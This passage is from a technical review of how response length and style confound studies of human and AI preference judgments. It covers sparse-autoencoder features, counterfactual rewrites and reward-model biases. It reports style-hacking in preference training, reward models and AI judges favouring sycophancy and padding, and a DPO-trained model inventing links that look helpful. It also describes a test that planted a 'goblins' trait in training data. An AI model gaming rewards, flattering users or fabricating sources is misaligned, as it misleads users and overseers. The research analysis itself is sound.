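| Reddit | Concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
| Reddit | Long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote | +29 | 20% |
| PRISM | Informative answer of several sentences, not a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Brief reply without explanation or guidance | −28 | 16% |
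| Tulu | Short, minimal response | −34 | 42% |

The HH-RLHF and LMArena figures are close to zero, as expected if length explains these features' link to people's choices and the control removes it. The other figures are among the largest in their datasets, and some of those features clearly involve more than length. PRISM's feature separates answers from refusals. In Tulu, short responses may often be poor ones, since that dataset also has a feature for coherent, fluent language (+43 points).

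The two seemingly contradictory Reddit results may be compatible, because each comes from a regression on only the pairs in which that feature is active, about a fifth of the total. A direct comment may have beaten a rambling one in some pairs, and a detailed comment may have beaten a thin one in others. It is still odd that a feature called "long" predicts the winner so strongly with length held constant. Either the label describes the feature poorly, or the control has not removed all of the effect of length.

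### Limits of a straight-line control

The control assumes that each extra word changes the log-odds by the same amount, unlike Chatbot Arena's ratio or AlpacaEval's tanh term.

An extreme example shows that a straight line can fail badly. One response is 10 words longer than the other in half the pairs and 300 words longer in the rest. Judges pick the longer response 70% of the time in both cases. An SAE feature is positive when response A is longer and negative when response B is longer, and it carries no other information.

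A wins 70% of the time when the feature is positive and 30% when it is negative, so the feature's sign fully accounts for the win rate. Word count adds nothing to the fit, and its coefficient is zero. The regression therefore gives a change in win rate of +40 points "with length held constant", even though the feature only records which response is longer. Real features will be less extreme, but any feature that records which response is longer can get a larger coefficient in this way when judges care more about that than about the exact number of words.

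An analyst could reduce the problem by using a nonlinear length term or by comparing only responses of similar length. The analyst could also remove length before training the SAE, by subtracting from each number in the embedding difference the part that the length difference predicts. This would leave the SAE less length information to build features from, but it would also remove some meaning, because more detailed responses are usually longer.

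The regression for Markdown also controls only for word count, not for refusals. Refusals probably contain little Markdown, and LMArena voters strongly reject them, so part of the +19 points may come from refusals. Movva and colleagues did run this check on another feature, and found that LMArena voters still disliked responses that avoided sexual content after controlling for refusals. The same check would be easy to run for Markdown.

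### Limits of the description test

The test for each description is lenient. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. A feature that tracks only length but is described as "gives concrete examples" would reach 0.2 if its activations were all the same size and the longer response gave more examples in just 60% of pairs.

Most descriptions probably fit better than that, but the average correlation was only 0.33. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because the checking model can answer only "A", "B" or "neither", while activations vary continuously. Movva and colleagues sensibly call the descriptions a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of activations.

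Their instructions to the describing model may also make length harder to name. The model must name a trait that a single response could have, without using comparative words such as "more". "Is longer" would break that rule, but "gives a verbose response" would not.

One robustness check by Movva and colleagues hints that length and meaning can be hard to tell apart. They reran the method on HH-RLHF with a different embedding model and matched each feature to the one from the other run with the most similar description. A feature described as withholding instructions for a harmful or rude action was matched with one described as responding briefly without specific information. These may be two different features, since the matching used descriptions rather than activations. They may also be the same feature described in two ways, because refusals tend to be both brief and unspecific.

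Three outside researchers also rated 47 features that predicted people's choices, and found all 47 clear and 41 helpful. They judged whether each description made sense and seemed worth exploring, so their ratings cannot show whether a feature stands for length.

### Comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI

Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis et al.) also finds traits without a predefined list. Its rules explain the votes, so it covers expressed preferences but not measurable ones.

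Movva and colleagues took the top ten SAE features and the top ten rules for each of five datasets and entered each set into a regression with length. Of the 50 SAE features, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 rules. When both sets were in the same regression, 34 features and 21 rules were significant. The rules did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where all eight significant rules remained significant in the joint regression, compared with four of the eight significant SAE features.

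They also note that none of the rules captured LMArena voters' preference for Markdown. That seems specific to this run rather than a limit of the method, since Findeis and colleagues' own tests on Chatbot Arena data included a rule that favours numbered lists.

The two methods' regressions use different inputs, which matters more for confounding than how many features are significant. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a model reads each pair of responses and marks which one fits the rule, and the regression uses those marks. The result therefore concerns the described trait, at least as that model labels it. The SAE regression uses feature activations, so a result for a feature described as "gives examples" may instead reflect something else that activates the feature.

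Movva and colleagues use marks like these to compare datasets. GPT-5-mini marked 10,000 pairs from each dataset for a chosen set of traits, and they used these marks in the length-controlled regression. An informal, expressive tone raised the win rate on LMArena but lowered it on PRISM. With this approach, what is measured matches the feature's name more closely, but a marking model may still mark longer responses as having more of almost any trait.

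### Applying the method to AI judges

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, used the same type of SAE to study the preferences of AI judges. They combined 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM, and collected choices from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each judge agreed with people on about 70% of pairs and with the other two judges on about 82%.

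A single SAE covered all the pairs, and 18 of its 32 features had descriptions that passed the test. That test was somewhat easier than Movva and colleagues' because it used 100 pairs with large activations, where a trait should be most obvious. Passing it is therefore weaker evidence that a description fits the ordinary pairs that also enter the regression.

The autoencoder's features predicted the three judges' choices with AUCs of 0.61, 0.65 and 0.66. Neural networks trained directly on the choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of their 32 features could be described reliably. Those networks also saw the prompts, so the comparison is not quite even. Still, the autoencoder's readable features account for less than half of what can be predicted about each judge's choices.

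Wedgwood and colleagues also measure the change in win rate, with the same linear control for word count. People and AI judges saw the same pairs, so a difference between their results cannot come from how the responses were produced. However, if a feature mixes length with meaning, the comparison cannot show whether the judges disagree about length or meaning.

This matters most for the analysis of askacademia, a Reddit forum for questions about academic life. Many SAE features there represented wordiness and formality. Reddit users tended to prefer concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1, the only AI judge in this part of the study, favoured longer and more formal ones. The analysis controlled for length throughout, so either formality affects preferences independently of length or the linear control did not remove all of length's effect.

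The human preference labels should be checked for accidental reversal, though. GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of pairs in askacademia and a second forum, legaladvice, below the 50% expected by chance. Their preferences could be that different, since upvotes may reward jokes or early comments. But if the labels were reversed, the true agreement would be about 70%, the same as in the main dataset. The legaladvice results are also strange because Reddit users appeared to favour automated comments that pointed to outside resources, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured such comments.

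Wedgwood and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. A reversal would mean that Reddit users also favour longer, more formal comments. It would not affect the finding that GPT-5.1 favours them, because that finding depends only on GPT-5.1's choices.

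## Sparse autoencoder features inside models

Studies that use an SAE inside a language model have to choose how to aggregate feature activations across tokens. Depending on the method, response length can distort the results even if the judges have no preference about length.

### From tokens to one number per response

Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens purely by chance. The probability that it fires at least once in a response of $n$ tokens is

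$$1-(1-0.001)^n,$$

which is 18% for 200 tokens and 45% for 600. An analyst who takes the maximum activation, or just asks whether the feature appears, will find it much more often in long responses.

That is enough to make judges appear to prefer the feature when they don't. Suppose every pair in a dataset has one response of 600 tokens and one of 200, and judges pick the longer one 60% of the time for reasons unrelated to the feature. The feature will appear only in the chosen response in 26% of pairs and only in the rejected response in 21%, an odds ratio of 1.26. With 10,000 pairs, this is about eight standard errors from no effect. An SAE may have thousands of rare features, and judges would appear to prefer nearly all of them on this test.

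Averaging a feature's activation over all tokens can instead make judges seem to dislike it when they don't. If a polite opener activates a feature at 1 on five tokens, the mean is 0.025 in a 200-token response and 0.008 in a 600-token one. When the longer response wins, judges will seem to dislike the opener, even if both responses begin with the same words.

The next table compares four aggregation rules, assuming every firing has an activation of 1. Each cell shows the average result for 200 tokens and then for 600.

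| Rule | Opener on five tokens | Random firing on 0.1% of tokens | Random firing on 10% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 → 1 | 0.18 → 0.45 | 1 → 1 |
| Mean | 0.025 → 0.008 | 0.001 → 0.001 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Sum | 5 → 5 | 0.2 → 0.6 | 20 → 60 |
| Last token | 0 → 0 | 0.001 → 0.001 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

Summing a feature's activations across the response handles the opener correctly, but it triples the value of any feature that occurs at a steady rate when the response is three times as long. Using only the last token avoids this arithmetic link to length, but it can miss the opener and may reflect how a response ends more than the response as a whole. This matters if many responses end with an offer of further help.

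The best rule therefore depends on the trait. The maximum is reasonable for a trait that a single occurrence establishes, such as a refusal, and the mean is better for a continuous one, such as a formal tone. An analyst who applies one rule to thousands of features will get some of them wrong.

Analysts can also leave some tokens out when selecting features. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) selects features by their mean activation on content-bearing tokens only, to avoid generic features and features that respond to the chat template. This makes sense for finding features about meaning, but it would hide the filler that a study of style looks for.

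### Filler and polite openers in DSPA

*DSPA* steers a language model by editing its SAE features during generation, without retraining it. To decide which features to edit, the method measures each feature's activation density, the share of response tokens on which it fires. A feature that fires only on the opening words therefore has a lower density in a longer response.

The method uses about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI ratings. For each prompt feature $i$ and response feature $j$ it computes

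$$A_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_i(x_k)\,\big[\rho_j(y_{c,k})-\rho_j(y_{r,k})\big].$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the density of feature $j$ in the chosen or rejected response, and $g_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is unusually dense in the prompt and 0 otherwise. A negative $A_{ij}$ means that, for prompts with feature $i$, feature $j$ tends to be denser in rejected responses.

To see which response features matter most overall, *DSPA* sums $A_{ij}$ over all prompt features for each one. The 50 response features with the lowest totals form the "ablate" set, and the 50 with the highest form the "augment" set. GPT-5-mini then describes each feature and sorts the descriptions into four categories.

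| Category | Ablate set | Augment set | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse | 34 | 28 | 15 |
| Grammatical | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Content | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Structure | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The strongest feature in the ablate set represents filler phrases that smooth conversation and request clarification. The second represents illegal or harmful activities and is the only clearly safety-related feature. The third represents polite openers, and features for brief acknowledgements and discourse markers are also in the top ten.

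Response length could explain why the ablate set contains openers, even if judges don't dislike filler. If UltraFeedback's chosen responses are longer on average, openers make up a smaller share of their tokens, and this dilution alone would push openers into the ablate set. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the augment set also contains openers, including "affirmative explanatory openings" and polite phrases that introduce a request. Recomputing the densities on the first 100 tokens of each response would help to determine how much dilution matters.

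The ranking also favours common features. If a feature fires on 20% of tokens, its rate can easily differ by two percentage points between responses, but this is rare for a feature that fires on 0.1%. Conversational phrases and function words occur in answers on every topic, so discourse features may be more common among the top-ranked features than in the random sample partly because they fire often. A random sample matched on firing rate would be a fairer comparison.

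The feature descriptions are also uncertain, since nobody systematically checked them. For example, the description of the illegal activities feature comes from an SAE fine-tuned on HH-RLHF, but the feature with the same number in the original SAE has a description about hedging and confusion.

### Removing and boosting the features

During generation, *DSPA* picks the 32 densest features in the prompt and uses them to select the 16 response features with the lowest scores. At each token it reduces whichever of these are active, stopping at zero. AI judges scored the models before and after the edits on two benchmarks of open-ended answers.

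| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.91 → 4.39 | 17.54 → 19.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.39 → 5.02 | 21.12 → 20.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.12 → 4.86 | 13.47 → 17.83 |

Boosting the high-scoring features worked less well than removal. In a cheaper version of MT-Bench, Gemma-2-9B scored 3.48 with removal alone, 3.05 with boosting alone and 3.60 with both. Combining the two at high strengths caused a sharp drop. *DSPA* attributes this to boosting having no upper limit, so it can push a feature to extreme values.

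Longer answers do not seem to explain the gains, since the edited Gemma models wrote slightly shorter AlpacaEval answers than the originals. This evidence is stronger for Gemma-2-2B, which improved on AlpacaEval, than for Gemma-2-9B, which improved only on MT-Bench. However, Gemma-2-9B's MT-Bench gains extend to coding, maths and science, where a chattier style should help less.

The effect of removing the openers on length is less clear. A separate test switched off one feature at a time and measured several aspects of style. Under the table's sign convention, switching off the polite-opener feature made answers slightly wordier, but the paper's text associates the most-edited features with greater concision. The sign may be reversed in either the table or the text.

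These experiments show that the features affect what the models write and that AI judges often prefer the edited answers, but not that the original UltraFeedback judges disliked polite openers. A feature could enter the ablate set because of dilution and still be worth removing.

### The share of style features in preference training

Ferrao and colleagues studied which features preference training uses, rather than comparing the two responses in a pair. They froze a Gemma model and added a small adapter that raises or lowers SAE features at one layer. They trained the adapter on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a relative of DPO that divides each response's log-probability by its length.

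A language model classified the SAE features from their descriptions. Style features covered formatting, lists and punctuation, while alignment features covered concepts such as ethics, safety and honesty. The model's labels agreed moderately to well with manual labels, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.76.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Style share of active features | 19% → 50% | 12% → 42% |
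| Alignment share of active features | 23% → 13% | 19% → 9% |
| Loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss with style edits switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Loss with alignment edits switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |

The first two rows show the figure for the ordinary SAE before the arrow and the figure for the adapter after it. Ferrao and colleagues divided each rise in loss by the number of features in the category. They found that a style feature mattered about 37 times as much as an alignment feature in the small model and nearly six times as much in the large one. They call this "style-hacking" and conclude that training rewards presentation as a substitute for quality.

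The evidence that style features matter more than alignment features is much stronger for Gemma-2-2B than for Gemma-2-9B. Dividing the rise in loss by the number of features in a category ignores how often the adapter uses each one. If the rise is instead divided by each category's share of the adapter's active features, style features are still about 13 times as important as alignment features in Gemma-2-2B, but slightly less important in Gemma-2-9B.

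Retraining without the style features supports the same conclusion. The small adapter's loss rose to 3.90, but the large adapter's reached 2.62, close to the original 2.46. The larger model could apparently satisfy most of the training objective without these features, so its use of style may have been convenient rather than necessary.

The style features also affected length in opposite directions in the two models. On AlpacaEval, the adapter shortened the small model's average answer from 1,565 to 1,095 and lengthened the large model's from 1,323 to 1,532. When the style features were removed, the small model's average rose to 1,363 and the large model's fell to 1,196. Length is therefore not a reliable stand-in for style features, and controlling for it may not remove their influence.

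The adapters also cut the large model's length-controlled win rate from 34.7% to 0.2%, and removing the style features raised it only to 5.6%. The model's score on a maths test fell from 76% to zero. Because the adapters lowered training loss while making the answers much worse, they may use features quite differently from ordinary preference training.

*DSPA* notes that its features are mainly conversational, while those in Ferrao and colleagues' study concern structure. The two results are compatible because the phrases that differ between chosen and rejected responses need not be the features easiest for an adapter to exploit. The two studies also define their categories differently.

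### Goodfire's analysis of the Dolci dataset

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict what a model will learn from preference data before training it. Most of them work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Their main dataset is Dolci, about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the open OLMo models.

For each feature and response they compute the maximum activation and the firing frequency, which is the share of tokens on which the feature fires:

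$$X^{\max}_{f}=\max_t a_{t,f},\qquad X^{\mathrm{freq}}_{f}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{a_{t,f}>0\}.$$

One of the two analyses starts from the prompt and identifies which features change between rejected and chosen responses. The other starts from a group of related features and identifies the parts of the dataset where judges favour or reject that group. In the second analysis, a feature counts as present if it fires on more than 1% of a response's tokens. It scores +1 if present only in the chosen response, −1 if present only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise.

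The threshold filters out stray firings in long responses, as intended, but it also makes detection of the five-token opener depend on response length. The opener makes up 2.5% of a 200-token response and 0.8% of a 600-token one, so it counts as present in the short response and absent from the long one.

Bhalla and colleagues note that if chosen responses are longer, features may cross the threshold more often on the chosen side throughout the dataset. This is true of some features. A feature that fires at random on 1.5% of tokens crosses the threshold in 58% of 200-token responses and about 80% of 600-token responses. But a feature that fires at random on 0.5% of tokens crosses it in 8% of 200-token responses and 3% of 600-token responses, so it is less likely to count as present in longer responses.

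Their remedy is to compare similar pairs with the rest of the dataset. They sort the pairs into 512 clusters by which features appear in either response, and for cluster $B$ and feature group $m$ they compute

$$\Delta_{B,m}=\bar u_{m}^{\,\text{inside }B}-\bar u_{m}^{\,\text{outside }B},$$

where $\bar u_m$ is the average score of the features in the group. If longer chosen responses raise a feature group's score by 0.05 everywhere, the subtraction removes it.

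The subtraction fails if the length difference varies by topic. Suppose chosen responses are 400 tokens longer than rejected ones when the request is to write a story, but the same length when it is to classify a headline. The extra firings in the stories will then look like a preference specific to stories. The method also removes real preferences that apply everywhere, so $\Delta$ would be zero for bold text if judges liked it equally in every cluster.

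Goodfire's online viewer for the Dolci data applies a further correction by default, subtracting the average for the feature group and the average for the data cluster before ranking results. This would remove the effect of length if length raised every feature group's score equally for stories. Some of the effect remains because length affects common features, rare features and openers differently.

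### The split-half check

To filter out noise, Bhalla and colleagues split the dataset into odd and even rows, recompute each effect on both halves, and keep only the effects that have the same sign in both.

Requiring an effect to have the same sign in both halves of the data is a weak test, because the signs will agree about half the time even if there is no real effect. The analysis has 814 feature groups and 512 clusters, or about 417,000 combinations, so a great many could pass by chance. Ranking those that pass by the smaller of their two effects helps more, because it favours results that are large in both halves.

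A split-half check does not detect confounding by length. If chosen responses are longer in the odd rows, they will be longer in the even rows too, so the false effect will appear in both halves.

As a better test of the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained a model on Dolci with DPO and compared its responses before and after. The feature-based predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed ($R^2=0.9$), while the prompt-based ones explained 58%. This shows that the analysis picks up something the model learns, but not whether the model learned the meaning in a feature's description or a correlated trait, such as length.

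### Ways of suppressing an unwanted signal

Once a feature group looks undesirable, a developer can try to stop the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues describe four methods, shown here for bold text.

| Method | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes pairs or individual tokens in which bold text explains the preference |
| Inoculation prompting | Asks for bold text in the training prompts, then drops the request after training |
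| Activation steering | Pushes the model's internal activations toward bold text during training |
| Reward shaping | Subtracts a score for bold text from the reward |

Inoculation prompting and activation steering may seem backwards, since both encourage the unwanted trait. The idea is that if the prompt or the push already accounts for the bold text, training has less reason to make it a habit. Reward shaping is more direct. With $s(x,y)$ measuring the trait and $\lambda$ setting the strength of the correction, the new reward is

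$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y).$$

They tested the methods on bold text, em dashes, emojis, horizontal rules and tables, counting each with a simple text search. Filtering out tokens and reshaping the reward worked best, usually with little loss of accuracy on other tasks.

But targeting one kind of formatting often reduced other kinds too. A detector for bold text may be detecting heavily formatted answers in general. SAE features were more selective than the other detectors, but they reduced formatting less overall. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that an SAE may split bold text into several features, such as one for Markdown and another for LaTeX, so that suppressing one leaves the others active.

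To test the method against a known answer, the researchers planted artificial traits in about 5% of the training data. One trait was a habit of mentioning goblins, and the model then did so in about half of its responses on a set of benchmark tasks. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the method identified the planted goblins and that the interventions removed them.

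Goblins are an easy case for token filtering because the trait consists of particular words. Filtering was less reliable for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness and formality. It would probably be unreliable for length too, since no particular token makes a response long. Goodfire lists longer answers among the unintended behaviors that models learn from preference training, but its case studies do not test a correction for them.

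The interventions also did not fully correct some real examples. After DPO, the model added more links to answers on sensitive topics, and nearly all of them were made up. Goodfire describes this as learning the appearance of helpfulness. The best intervention significantly reduced the number of false links but did not return it to its level before DPO. For sycophantic answers to physics questions, the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance.

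### Reward models and reasoning models

Researchers can also train an SAE on the reward model itself, which shows more directly what raises a score. An early attempt was *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. It identified features with a large effect on the reward, but these features did not account for all of the differences in reward between responses. Commenters objected that simpler inspection already reveals a reward model's bias toward length. The objection is fair, since plotting scores against word counts can show this bias without an SAE.

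The 2025 paper *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* builds the SAE into the reward model, which it calls SARM. The score is a weighted sum of feature activations:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_j w_j f_j(x,y).$$

A reader can see how much each feature adds to a score, and a developer can change a weight directly. But a weight is only as informative as the feature's description, which may not mention that the feature is linked to length.

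Information about length may also be spread over many features. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, a 2025 study of models that reason step by step before answering, found that the features' decoder columns form clusters by response length. Deleting one feature labelled "long response" may therefore leave plenty of information about length in the others. However, the clustered features could represent difficulty or a habit of checking earlier steps rather than length itself, because harder problems tend to need longer reasoning.

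### Controls for length at the feature level

An analyst has at least six ways to check whether a feature's link to preference comes from length. The main feature analyses in the three studies above used few of them.

| Control | Use in the three studies |
|---|---|
| Correlate each feature with length | Not used |
| Compare with a length-only predictor | Not used |
| Match pairs on length | Not used |
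| Regress length out | Not used, though Bhalla and colleagues subtract a dataset-wide average |
| Truncate responses to equal length | Not used |
| Intervene on the feature | Used in all three |

Correlating each feature with length, using differences within pairs, is the easiest check and should come first. It is especially informative when run with both maximum and mean aggregation. If a feature's correlation with length is positive under one and negative under the other, the aggregation is probably responsible.

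A predictor that uses only length provides a baseline for judging the features. If length alone predicts 60% of choices in new data and length plus 500 features predicts 61%, the features have added very little, however meaningful their descriptions sound. The length model should also allow for a nonlinear relationship between length and choice.

Matching keeps only pairs whose responses have nearly the same number of tokens, for example within 5%. This largely removes the arithmetic problems of the maximum, mean and sum without assuming any particular relationship between length and preference. However, it discards many pairs, and those that remain may come from unusual prompts, such as requests with a word limit.

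Regression keeps all the pairs, and studies of embedding differences already use it. It needs more care with token-level features, because their chance of appearing does not rise linearly with length. For the random feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens, going from 200 to 600 tokens raises the chance of at least one firing by 27 percentage points, but going from 1,000 to 1,400 raises it by only 12. A linear length term will miss this difference. The analyst could instead calculate how often each feature should appear by chance in a response of a given length, and test whether it appears more often than that in chosen responses.

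Truncation compares only the start of each response, such as the first 200 tokens. This is easy with models that process text from left to right, because later tokens don't affect earlier activations and the analyst can ignore them. The five-token opener then has a mean of 0.025 in both responses. But truncation cuts off closing offers and conclusions, which the judge saw. Sampling 200 tokens at random from each response would include some endings, but in a 600-token response it would miss all five opener tokens about 13% of the time.

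Intervention is the only one of the six methods that changes the feature, so it can show that a feature affects a model's writing or training loss, which correlation can't. To learn whether the feature has its effect by changing answer length, the analyst also has to measure how the edit changes length and have judges compare answers of similar length. *DSPA* checked output lengths, and Ferrao and colleagues reported length-controlled win rates. Both checks cover only the edited model's answers, so they can't show whether length influenced which features looked important in the original preference data.

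Even a careful intervention can change several things at once. Turning down a feature for polite openers may also alter the tone, the length and the first sentence of the actual answer. If judges prefer the result, any of those changes could be the reason.

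## Experiments that change length or style and keep the content

A researcher can also create a counterfactual pair by rewriting a response to change one trait, such as length, while keeping the content. If nothing else differs and a judge consistently prefers one version, the trait must be the reason. An ordinary preference pair can't support this conclusion because its two responses usually differ in other ways too.

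### How researchers make a counterfactual pair

Bharadwaj and colleagues ask GPT-4o to rewrite its own answers. Their instruction for length is "Adjust the original response to make it longer, but change *nothing* else". In their formatting example, a sentence about exercise becomes a numbered list. Both versions name the same three benefits (a healthier heart, stronger bones and a better mood), so if a reward model scores the list higher, the content is very unlikely to be the reason.

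The quantity of interest is the average effect of the trait on the score,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y^{(1)}) - r(x, y^{(0)})\,],$$

where $y^{(1)}$ and $y^{(0)}$ are the same response with and without the trait. A dataset contains only one of the two, and the rewrite supplies the other.

Rewrites often change more than the experimenter asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) tested whether starting a film review with a vowel changes a reward model's score, which it should not. They deliberately added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, so one began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". When GPT-4o rewrote this review to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. An experimenter who compared the original with the rewrite would wrongly conclude that the reward model strongly penalizes reviews that start with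 a vowel.

The solution is to rewrite each review twice. GPT-4o rewrites the corrected review to start with "It" again, and this version also scores −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero, because neither has typos. In another review, the first rewrite changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and the second produced "My ex-girlfriend". The unintended change to "ex-girlfriend" is therefore in both of the versions that the experimenter compares.

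Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives an unbiased estimate under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the trait. Typo corrections plausibly meet the first assumption, since GPT-4o fixes typos whatever else it changes.

Length is harder to isolate because lengthening a response tends to add facts and shortening it tends to remove them. The lengthened exercise answer that added jogging and cortisol would probably lose both if GPT-4o shortened it again. The effect measured with a double rewrite would then still include the effect of the extra facts. That is fine for predicting what happens when a model writes more, but it doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

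Rewrites therefore need checking. A program can count words or headings, a second model can judge whether the meaning has changed, and people can read a sample. Another check is to reverse the change with a second rewrite and compare the scores, which should match the originals if only the trait has changed. When Reber and colleagues changed sentiment in HH-RLHF and then changed it back, the scores did not return to their original values.

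### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. They split the quality of an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ into two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x).$$

Desirability, $D$, covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity, and is by definition independent of length. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, and tends to grow with length.

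To test this, they had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval instructions under different prompts. GPT-4 also judged each answer against its own ordinary answer, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. Some prompts asked for biased, illogical, toxic or self-contradictory answers, and another asked for wordy answers full of trivia and tangents. All of these answers won much less than half the time, although their entropy was similar to the ordinary answers' entropy.

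The most informative test repeated GPT-4's answer three times, which adds length but no content. As the judge, GPT-4 preferred the single copy. When the much smaller Llama 3 8B was the judge, the repeated answers had a significantly higher win rate, so some weak judges seem to reward length itself.

Answers prompted to be concise won 16% of the time, and answers prompted to be detailed won 66%. Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for answers in each of five word-count ranges and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

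| Average words | Entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 364 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 414 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 435 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 447 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 456 | 67.0% |

The win rate dips in the longest range even though entropy is still rising, which the paper attributes to a loss of desirability, such as poorer consistency. That explanation fits badly with the paper's definition of desirability as independent of length. It also shows how flexible the theory is, since any result that information mass fails to predict can be attributed to desirability.

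These pairs are also not strict counterfactuals, because GPT-4 wrote a new answer for each prompt instead of editing an old one. A detailed answer may contain better facts as well as more of them, and entropy doesn't measure whether a fact is useful. The experiments support the claim that a strong judge's preferences depend on more than word count, but they don't show that information explains the whole effect of length.

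Hu and colleagues also built a benchmark called AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a GPT-4 answer in the same word-count range. They used it to re-examine three sizes of the Tulu 2 model after DPO had raised their win rates and lengthened their answers. Between 68% and 84% of the gain in win rate remained when the GPT-4 answers were of similar length.

They criticise AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate for disagreeing with human raters. Their raters preferred GPT-4's concise answers to its ordinary ones only 11% of the time, while the length-controlled rate was 35%. But that rate estimates what would happen at equal length, so raw human votes are the wrong standard. When the competing answers were of similar length, raters preferred the concise ones 30% of the time. For detailed answers, matching lengths in the same way reduces the gap between the length-controlled rate and human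 votes from 7.5 points to 1.9. The length-controlled rate looks much better on this comparison, though not perfect.

Hu and colleagues found that raters chose detailed answers over ordinary ones 62% of the time. In later experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, GPT-4o made answers longer under instructions to change nothing else, and people chose the longer version only about a third of the time. These results are consistent with people preferring more information rather than length itself.

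### Five traits in "Flattery, Fluff, and Fog"

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 queries for each trait. They used double rewriting, so the length test compares a lengthened answer with GPT-4o's shortened version of it. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

They report skew and miscalibration. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the trait. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. The table gives the average skew for four reward models and the skew for people.

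| Trait | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people | About 50% |

Across all models and traits, the models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. On jargon, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time. Two judges with these skews would disagree on about 49% of pairs if their choices were unrelated, so the reward models were no better than chance at predicting which jargon-filled answers people would accept. The AI judges in the study (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose the sycophantic version especially often, 75% to 85% of the time.

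The evidence that people dislike padding is fairly good overall but weak for any single pair. It comes from 89 pairs with a clear majority, so the true figure could plausibly be between 24% and 44%. The published agreement rate implies that the three raters were unanimous on only 14 of those pairs, about as many as random choices would produce. Some of the disagreement between models and people on length is therefore probably noise in the human votes. The vagueness result is weak for a different reason. Its queries needed specialist knowledge, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves, having already described a preference for vague answers as a flaw.

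A high skew can also come from a small bias, because skew counts which version scores higher and ignores by how much. If a reward model gives every list 0.1 points more than the equivalent prose, its skew is 100%, but under the Bradley-Terry formula the list has only a 52.5% chance of being preferred. In a real comparison, almost any difference in content could outweigh those 0.1 points.

To see where the preferences might come from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. For each trait, they counted how often it appeared in both responses, in neither, only in the chosen one, or only in the rejected one. When only one response was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

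They then correlated each trait with choice in the rewritten pairs. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. They describe the traits as nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices, but the change of sign matters more, because the model tends to give higher scores to traits that people tend to reject. The correlation between length and human choice was about the same in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter version. A simple length skew in the training labels therefore does not seem to explain why the reward models score longer responses higher.

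### How few examples create a format preference

Zhang and colleagues removed one format pattern at a time from existing responses and asked several judges to compare the two versions, using 200 pairs per pattern. An unbiased judge should choose the formatted version about half the time.

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
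| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

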